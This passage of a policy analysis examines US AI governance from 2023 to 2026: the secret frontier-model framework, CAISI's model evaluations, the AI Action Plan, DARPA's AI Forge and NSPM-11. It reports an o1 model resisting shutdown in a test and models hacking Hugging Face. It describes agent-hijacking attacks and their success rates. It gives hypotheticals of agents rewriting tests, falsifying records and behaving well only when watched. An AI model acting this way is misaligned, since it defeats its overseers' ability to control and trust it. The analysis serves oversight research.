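The White House completed the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the text with these companies and several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but did not let them photograph it and had no plans to publish it.

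The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". There is good reason to hide a cyber benchmark, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a published one. That reason applies much less to rules on confidentiality or on how companies choose trusted partners, and the official did not explain why those had to be secret.

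The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cites people briefed on the meetings, who said that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. "National security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the order. Officials might use the phrase to review a model like Alder, or even one that evades control, but a developer could not tell from the wording whether they would. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September cites a source who described the definition as the government telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they are making one.

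Open models are excluded. Nolan (2026) observed in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers also feared losing customers to closed models that appeared to have government approval.

Two other leaked details bear on autonomous misbehaviour. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which Biden's reporting duty did not do. But the restriction would come late, because officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then a model may have spent weeks working on the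 company's own systems.

The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. The omission was conspicuous because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Axios raised the omission, a White House official said only that the White House was still working with industry to implement the framework.

Most objections were to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling", and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected a more arbitrary and burdensome system than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge. Companies worried that firms which had not been briefed might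 not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Congressional Research Service had already warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks.

A coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

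### "Safety" and "security" in the texts

The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as continuing "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security. It gives encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. The orders' wording supports this reading, since the title of the 2023 order begins with "Safe" and the word "safety" does not occur in the 2026 order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* likewise describes a move from public discussion of AI safety towards classified assessment.

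The contrast exaggerates how much the 2023 order dealt with alignment. Biden's provisions on dangerous models were mostly about misuse, including cyberattacks. The Service's example of security is also too narrow for the 2026 order. Trump wanted to protect American AI from theft, but the new category is about attacks that people might carry out with a model. The order mentions AI agents only in the passage where Trump tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Both presidents worried about hackers, but Trump left weapons and human control out of the definition and moved the decision from a published text to a classified process.

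Klare lists rogue behaviour by AI models among the developments that made the administration more cautious. It may have influenced the officials involved, but Executive Order 14409 does not refer to it.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the order, fits the Service's reading less well. It requires any AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on both, if Congress funds it.

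These requirements cover only the government's own systems and partly concern control over suppliers. The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. That rule does not prevent a system from making its own errors, such as deleting the wrong files. Trump signed the memorandum after a dispute in which Anthropic had tried to limit military uses of Claude.

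If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its national security contracts as far as the law allows. This requirement can be waived for up to a year. For a defence supplier, it gives controllability more practical force than the human-control clause in the 2023 order had.

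## National security evaluations in the July 2025 AI Action Plan

AISI, the government's testing institute, continued after the 2023 order ended, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate. Seven weeks later, in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House put it in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. Neither Lutnick nor the White House told it to test for autonomous misbehaviour, though both used wording broad enough to allow such tests.

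### From AISI to CAISI

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name.

CAISI would write guidelines on the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check the adversaries' systems for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". Lutnick also wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

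CAISI's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These match the first two entries on the list in Biden's October 2024 memorandum. The other two entries, autonomous malicious behaviour and the automated development of dangerous models, are missing. The memorandum was still in force, so CAISI could have tested for both, but a director allocating staff time had good reason to follow the secretary's newer list.

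Lutnick did not explain what makes a risk demonstrable. NIST had used a similar test in 2024, when it left "speculative risks" out of its guide to generative AI. By June 2025 this was a weaker reason for leaving out autonomy, because the British institute had published *RepliBench* and o1 had sometimes kept a process running against an adversary in the "Avoid Shutdown" task. If a risk is demonstrable when testers can show the capability in a laboratory, parts of autonomy qualified. Requiring that somebody has already suffered the harm would seem to exclude biological weapons made with a model's help, which were on the list.

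Early commentators disagreed about how much the institute had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

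### The dangers and the tasks

The Action Plan discusses testing frontier models near the end of its third and final part, on international diplomacy and security. In the text archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House warned that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It also listed "novel security vulnerabilities", which could mean flaws that let an attacker take over an AI system, or weaknesses the system creates in whatever depends on it.

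The White House wanted to test American models partly to learn what foreign adversaries might soon have. It argued that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are likely to indicate what those adversaries will have later. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), praised this reasoning in *Noteworthy* (2025), CNAS's annotated edition of the plan. The argument applies equally to autonomy, although the White House did not extend it that far. If an American agent can keep running after its engineers try to stop it, a Chinese agent may soon be able to do the same.

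| Task | Lead | Partners | Room for autonomous misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier systems for national security risks | CAISI | Developers; agencies expert in CBRNE and cyber risks | Yes, if CAISI counts it as a national security risk |
| Assess adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | CAISI | National security agencies | Yes, in foreign systems |
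| Study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points | CAISI | None named | No |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects | None named | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI and White House offices | Only if a foreign project reveals it |
| Share information on AI security threats to infrastructure | Homeland Security | CAISI; the National Cyber Director | Little, since the subject is threats |
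| Bring AI into incident response standards | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity companies | Yes, since systems can fail without an attacker |

The White House also wanted the Defense and Energy Departments, the intelligence agencies and NIST to recruit leading AI researchers. CAISI would hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and outside researchers could compare evaluation methods. It would also work with security agencies and research institutions to keep the national security tests up to date. These updates would be a good time to add an autonomy test, but no agency is assigned to propose one.

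All of these are "recommended policy actions". The passage on frontier models sets no deadline and no minimum number of models to evaluate, and it gives CAISI no power to demand access to a model. The White House was stricter in the next passage, on biosecurity. It recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

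### Autonomy, deception and alignment in the text

The plan makes very little use of the usual terms for loss of control. "Autonomous" describes drones and the systems the Pentagon would test at a virtual proving ground. "Alignment" refers to Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party talking points, to allies' export controls and to workforce investments. The White House did not mention self-replication, misalignment, loss of control or deception by a model. It did include control, along with interpretability, in a research programme, and acknowledged there that the behaviour of any specific system can be hard to predict.

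The plan's broadest phrase about risk is in its introduction, which CNAS reprinted. There the White House promised to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology, "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The wording separates these other risks from misuse and theft, so they could include an agent that deletes a company's backups on its own initiative.

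But the phrase is not a discreet reference to loss of control. The White House had already named self-replication and evasion of human control in documents published in 2023, so neither was unforeseen in July 2025. The plan also doesn't assign anyone to do the monitoring. Under the recommendations that follow, CAISI would work with agencies that know about weapons and hacking, whose staff are more likely to notice a new kind of cyberattack than an agent that has started to mislead its supervisors. An official who wants to study autonomous misbehaviour could cite the phrase, but it doesn't require anyone to study it.

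The passage on incident response is more practical. The White House wanted to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". It asked the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency to include AI in its response playbooks, and NIST to help equip response teams. Such preparation would help whether an intruder, a bad instruction or an AI agent acting unasked caused the failure. In a separate passage on infrastructure, the White House called for AI systems that can detect "performance shifts" in themselves, which might reveal that an agent had begun to behave differently.

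### Foreign models

The plan comes closest to describing a misbehaving model in its passage on foreign systems. CAISI and the security agencies were to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems used in American infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, deliberately built into a model, that a particular input triggers. For example, a foreign coding agent might work normally until it reads the name of a defence contractor in a file, then insert a flaw into the contractor's software.

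This is misuse by a developer or saboteur, because whoever planted the backdoor intended the flaw, even though the user never asked for it. Testing for it would still involve many of the same steps as testing for autonomous misbehaviour, since in both cases the tester gives the agent ordinary work and watches for harmful actions that the user did not request. If the agent did something harmful, the tester might not be able to tell whether a programmer in Beijing had planned it or training had produced it by accident.

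The White House did not ask for the same search in American systems. If one power company used a Chinese agent to manage its maintenance records, another used an American agent, and both agents started marking unfinished inspections as complete, the Chinese agent would plainly fall within the instruction. CAISI could examine the American one as a possible national security risk, but nothing in the plan would prompt it to.

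### What CAISI published

On 30 September 2025, CAISI released its first large public evaluation under its new name, which Lutnick credited to the plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It later published evaluations of other Chinese models, all of which were available for anyone to download at the time or soon afterwards.

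| Published | Model | What CAISI tested | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship, adoption | 40% on one set of cyber challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
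| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Performance, safeguards, hijacking | Overall about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber capabilities, jointly with UK AISI | Finished a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

The evaluations also covered the political part of the mandate. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

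To compare overall capability, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the results. The model's chance of solving the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where the DeepSeek model has a 50% chance, the OpenAI model has about 93%. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI put it at about eight, using some tests that were not public and a set of benchmarks it had committed to in advance.

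The formula measures capability alone, so a model that broke into systems unasked would get no separate mark for it.

The test of Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, was the most relevant to autonomy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

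The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete success that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks "when directed to do so" and given a way in. That conclusion addresses the capability part of the instruction in Biden's memorandum to test whether models can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The test network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the agent, so real networks would probably be harder to attack.

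### Whether hijacking counts as the model's conduct

The evaluations of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 included a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads while doing its job, to make it do something its user never wanted. For example, a manager might ask an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain an order to forward all the company's files to a stranger, which the agent might obey. CAISI describes such attacks as a key area of its work.

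CAISI worked on agent hijacking before it was given its current name. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published three days before Trump took office, describes how the tests work. The tester gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace and plants a malicious one in the data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. After red teams from both institutes wrote attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time.

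Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI warned against relying on average success rates, because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email matters much less than one that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such planted instructions. In simulations, its hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used HijackEval, a private test with four malicious tasks that an attacker could plant in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice cases to find the best ones for each model, then ran those on fresh cases, where none worked on GLM-5.2.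 An automated system that generated new attacks had more success, but needed more tries than it did with other open models.

In these tests, an attacker tells the agent to do things that neither its user nor its developer authorised, which makes hijacking a form of misuse by a third party. The score mostly measures how well the model separates its user's instructions from an attacker's. HijackEval would still record an agent as secure if it ignored every planted email but deleted a customer database because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

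CAISI could use the same test setup to measure how the model behaves on its own by running the legitimate tasks with no attack in the data. That would also give the hijacking tests a baseline, because testers could compare how often an agent leaks files with and without an attack.

The other published tests mostly concern users with bad intentions. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused any of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to build an exploit. CAISI noted that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

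### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The published reports on Chinese models account for only a handful of these. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* says the changes were meant to align the agreements with the Trump administration's priorities.

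The agreements considerably strengthened testing. CAISI now had five companies, up from the two AISI had begun with. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's original statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

Developers often give testers versions of a model with weakened safeguards or none. Testing these versions is the right way to measure what the model could do for a skilled criminal who had got around the safeguards, but a poor way to measure propensity, because customers will use a different version. If an agent without its safeguards moves money without permission, the tester learns little about how often the public version would do so. CAISI would need to test both versions, ideally on the same tasks.

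NIST did not list the subjects the agreements cover, so the public can't tell whether any of the 40 evaluations examined self-replication, deception or behaviour under ordinary instructions. CAISI may well have done unreleased work on these subjects.

### Safety under another name, or a narrower mandate

Many people who work on AI risk liked the plan. LawAI praised its treatment of interpretability and control, its plans for evaluations, and CAISI's role in setting standards. ARI, which had welcomed the renaming, found six areas where the plan would increase oversight and reduce risk without giving up America's lead. At IAPS, Joe O'Brien looked forward to better visibility of AI incidents, and Bill Anderson-Samways approved of the emphasis on military systems that don't fail unexpectedly. Withers pointed out that CAISI's survival had been in doubt, and hoped that its central role would help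 it attract staff and deal with companies more confidently.

Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* suggests that the evaluations might eventually have legal consequences. It highlights a recommendation that regulators explore, over time, "the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". A bank regulator might, for example, ask for evidence that an agent handling payments stays within its authority. That would address autonomous misbehaviour more than anything in the passage on national security does, even if the White House never mentioned that risk.

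On this view, officials kept most of the useful work and dropped vocabulary their party disliked. That explanation fits the research programme well but the national security passages less well, because the list of subjects changed along with the vocabulary. Biden's memorandum named autonomous behaviour as something to test, and Lutnick and the White House each left it off their new lists. CAISI's public reports then followed the new lists closely, with tests of hacking, biology, censorship and foreign competition.

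Public statements by the plan's signatories do not suggest that they had loss of control in mind. Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on the urgency of carrying out the plan. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of winning the race and the need to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI", a worry about how people in power might use it.

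The evidence favours the narrower reading for evaluations, but less was lost in practice than a comparison of the lists suggests. AISI's published tests under Biden had not measured propensity either, and CAISI later gained access to more companies and ran harder cyber tests. However, CAISI no longer had a clear instruction from its superiors to test what a model can do autonomously.

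## Research on interpretability and control in the AI Action Plan

CAISI's tests can measure what a model does, but they usually can't show why. In the first part of the AI Action Plan, on innovation, the White House recommended federal research into that question under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". It described the problem as unpredictability and did not mention misaligned goals, though the agency that carried out the main recommendation under that heading did mention them.

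### The problem the White House described

The White House did not define interpretability, control or robustness. Suppose an army depot uses an AI agent to order spare parts, and it orders 4,000 tyres for a unit with 12 trucks. Interpretability research would help an engineer find out what inside the model led to the order. Control research deals with the agent's own conduct, and would help the depot's staff keep it to what they intended and stop or correct it when it strayed. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack, so research on it deals mainly with misuse, such as a tyre supplier hiding instructions in its price list.

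In the text archived by AGORA, the White House wrote that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It said this can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, and so make advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". On this account, the main problem with opacity is that it keeps the armed forces from making full use of a valuable technology. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* went further, calling opacity a "serious national security risk" and unpredictability in defence systems unacceptable.

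Nothing in the passage suggests that a model might pursue a goal nobody gave it. Breaking Defense illustrated the problem with hallucination, in which a language model states falsehoods. That is a natural reading of the text, and a model can hallucinate without pursuing any goal.

### Whether naming misaligned goals would change the research

Unpredictable and misaligned behaviour overlap, but neither implies the other. A coding agent that rewrites the tests whenever it fails to fix a bug is misaligned but predictable. A translation model that occasionally drops the word "not" is unpredictable, but its goals are not the cause.

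Much of the research would be the same in either case. An engineer tracing the cause of the tyre order could use the same tools whether the agent had misread a number or had learned in training to keep stocks high no matter what. The research would differ where researchers take the agent's behaviour at face value.

| | If the agent makes mistakes | If the agent pursues the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
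| **Its own explanation of the order** | A useful clue | Possibly a cover story |
| **Tests before use** | More tests give a better estimate of how often it fails | It may behave well only when it detects a test |
| **Review by a second copy** | The copy will probably catch a random slip | The copy may have the same goal and approve the order |

Researchers who considered only mistakes could therefore build tools that worked well on the depot's everyday errors but failed on an agent that hid its reasons.

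Naming loss of control as a danger might also have affected policy beyond research. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS objected that the White House's focus on beating China downplayed the risk of "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They thought the two countries might need to agree on shared guardrails. Making American military AI more reliable is one more way to get ahead of China, but the United States also has an interest in China preventing loss of control.

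O'Brien nonetheless called the research recommendations "great to see". He wanted them to cover subjects that industry neglects, such as how agents behave when many of them interact.

### What DARPA put in its agenda

The White House's first recommendation was a technology development programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA launched it as AI Forge on 1 June 2026, just over ten months after the plan came out.

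DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the agenda for the first round, lists 15 research challenges, five in each of the three areas. To write it, DARPA drew on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

DARPA describes many AI failures as "failures of intent", in which a training objective doesn't capture what people wanted, or something a model learned in training fails badly in a new situation. It warns that an agent may be untrustworthy because of "internal misalignment", and considers the case of an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior". It wants evaluators to probe for deception and goal drift, but warns that automatic explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful" and that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are being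 evaluated.

The White House's silence on misalignment therefore seems to have done the programme little harm. Those who wrote the plan may never have meant to exclude misalignment, since DARPA consulted them. The companies may also have raised it at the workshop, but DARPA's agenda does not attribute individual challenges to anyone.

DARPA also covers groups of interacting agents, O'Brien's subject, but treats them as a security problem in which an adversary subverts some of the agents. That challenge would be a poor fit for a case in which ten agents each follow their instructions but together empty a depot's budget.

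The programme's purpose is still to get AI into use. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page presents it as a test of the hypothesis that shared research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. That is a reasonable aim for a defence agency, but it may make some conclusions unwelcome, especially that a type of system is not ready for use. One of the challenges concerns models that keep learning after deployment. DARPA says the operational benefits "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers how to stop adversaries from corrupting the process. But even without an adversary, such a model can drift away from the behaviour its testers saw.

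A second agenda, summarised in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has since appeared on the programme's website. The new agenda has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, assurance, which covers justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. In the control area, researchers are to examine whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as automated capabilities grow. One of the control challenges is to control autonomous research and development, the kind of autonomy that METR has been testing for in Anthropic's newest models.

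### Money and results by late 2026

In June 2026 DARPA asked American universities what they could contribute. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), anticipated several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads. Applicants list the computing they need separately.

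DARPA does not appear to have published a total budget. If it funded five projects at the first-round limit in each of two rounds a year, it would spend $15 million a year, excluding computing costs.

Many universities responded, and in August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge* notes that the first round has closed, but there appears to be no public announcement of awards. Projects run for 12 months, so the first results are unlikely before the second half of 2027. At the rate METR measured between 2023 and early 2026, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about sevenfold during a single project.

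The rules also limit each university to one proposal per round, on one challenge, and require the lead researcher to be a US citizen or permanent resident. National laboratories can't participate, although the government relies on them for its classified tests of models. But DARPA wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so any AI developer could use it, including those that don't sell to the Pentagon.

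The White House's second recommendation was to prioritize the same research in a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which is meant to guide federal investment across agencies. The White House does not appear to have published the plan. Its science office issued a broader national security technology strategy dated August 2026. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* then reported that the office "still owes" an AI plan, probably this one. Until the White House publishes the plan, agencies other than DARPA and its partners have little guidance on how much weight to give control research.

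The remaining recommendation was a hackathon in which American academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". For nuclear weapons, "use control" means preventing unauthorized use. If the White House meant it in that sense, the testers would check whether the wrong person could operate a system, which is a question about misuse. An agent that exceeds its own authority would come under "effectiveness", if the tests covered it at all.

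In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) gave the view of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. They called the plan's attention to interpretability promising but, pointing to deep cuts across the government, thought the whole plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and timelines. Jenny Marron of IAPS had a similar worry. The three executive orders Trump issued alongside the plan were all about promoting American AI, and she asked whether the security parts would get orders too.

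Later signals were mixed. The White House put AI at the centre of its research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *AI, Quantum, and Security Top OSTP's Research Priorities*. But when Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, testified to Congress in January 2026, he summarised the Action Plan as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that by July, overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, while the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research. That pledge is for using AI to do science, not for studying whether people can control it.

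Federal interest in the subject predates the plan. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, counted "continued federal research into AI interpretability" among the ideas that the White House had taken from public comments. Under Biden, the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine-learning systems, in partnership with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. DARPA also has a separate programme, AI Quantified, on when people can rely on an AI system. In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to build and run evaluations for it (*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). The contract is worth more than twice the first-round limit for an AI Forge project.

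These figures cover single programmes and contracts, so they can't show which administration spent more. They do suggest that AI Forge continues earlier work at roughly the same scale, with a more explicit focus on misaligned agents, rather than being the "major investment" that ARI saw as central to the plan.

### Whom NSPM-11 binds

Stephenson and colleagues also wanted the government to favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, comes closest to this. It requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be steerable and controllable.

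The memorandum places this duty on agencies and affects developers only through the agencies' purchasing requirements. If the Air Force adopts an agent to schedule aircraft maintenance, it must ensure that the agent is controllable. The memorandum imposes no such duty on anyone when an airline adopts the same agent for the same job, or when the developer's own engineers use it to write code. The lack of a duty for developers' internal use may be the most important gap, because METR found that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and companies usually use their most capable models internally first.

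Even for the systems it covers, the memorandum is stricter about some qualities than others. Klare quotes its requirement for rigorous testing to assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability", a list that omits steerability and controllability. An agency could cite the broader duty as a reason to test for them, but it would have trouble finding a good test. DARPA concedes that current static benchmarks don't credibly predict how agents perform in the real world, and it hopes AI Forge will help produce better ones.

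Agencies can't easily wait for those results, because Trump also told them to speed up adoption and make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Until the results arrive, an official deciding whether an agent is controllable will have to rely heavily on what its developer discloses.

A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would improve that position somewhat. It would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Like the memorandum, it would not cover developers that don't work for the Pentagon.

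## US positions on loss of control at the AI summits

At the international AI summits that began in 2023, US officials agreed on texts with other governments. Two of these address loss of control more directly than most of the White House's domestic publications. None of the texts bound the United States to act. In February 2025, the Trump administration refused to sign a declaration that barely addressed loss of control.

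### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, starting two days after Biden signed the 2023 order. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which attributes the risks of the most capable models to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

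The Bletchley Declaration gave loss of control more prominence than the American documents had, presenting it and misuse as the two main ways a frontier model could cause harm. The July 2023 company pledges included self-replication in a list mostly about other dangers, and the 2023 executive order mentioned evasion of control as the last of three examples.

However, "issues of control" is a mild phrase that covers both a coding agent that tampers with its own tests and a system that nobody can shut down, and the governments did not say which worried them. The reference to alignment narrows the phrase by leaving out cases where people lose control even though the AI does exactly what they intended. This could happen if a ministry came to rely on AI so heavily that its staff could no longer make decisions without it.

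When the governments named specific fields in the Bletchley Declaration, they returned to the usual subjects of misuse, saying they were "especially concerned by such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology. An AI agent could also cause harm in these fields without being asked to, for example by crashing a hospital's patient monitors while testing its network for weaknesses, but the declaration gives no such example. It mentions deception only as "deceptive content", such as a faked video, and not as something a model might do to its supervisors.

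Control comes up once more, where the governments encourage developers and others to be open about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". A company could do this by publishing its plans on a web page.

On the second day a smaller group met to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China, along with companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They agreed that it was important to bring together governments and the developers in their countries. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

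### What Harris and Raimondo said

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she described the "existential threats of AI" as cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons. She did not mention loss of control, which is what many researchers mainly mean by that phrase.

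She mainly argued that other harms also feel existential to the people who suffer them. She gave four examples: an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman threatened with explicit deepfakes by an abusive partner, a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and disinformation that undermines democracy. The deepfakes and disinformation are misuse, but the other two are mistakes, so she accepted that AI can do harm without a malicious user. None of her examples involves a system that acts against its developers' intentions and resists correction.

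Harris wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", which could include loss of control. She may have avoided naming it because she was trying to turn attention from remote catastrophes to harms already happening. In this speech, she did not mention that Biden had just signed a definition that referred to evasion of human control. She described the company pledges as ranging from reporting vulnerabilities to keeping models "secure from bad actors", and left out their line on self-replication.

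Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came much closer to the declaration in her speech at the summit itself. She attributed the dangers of the most advanced AI "both to misuse and risks these systems may not operate as we intend" (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). She also announced AISI, which would test for "known risks and emerging risks", and promised a formal partnership with its new British counterpart.

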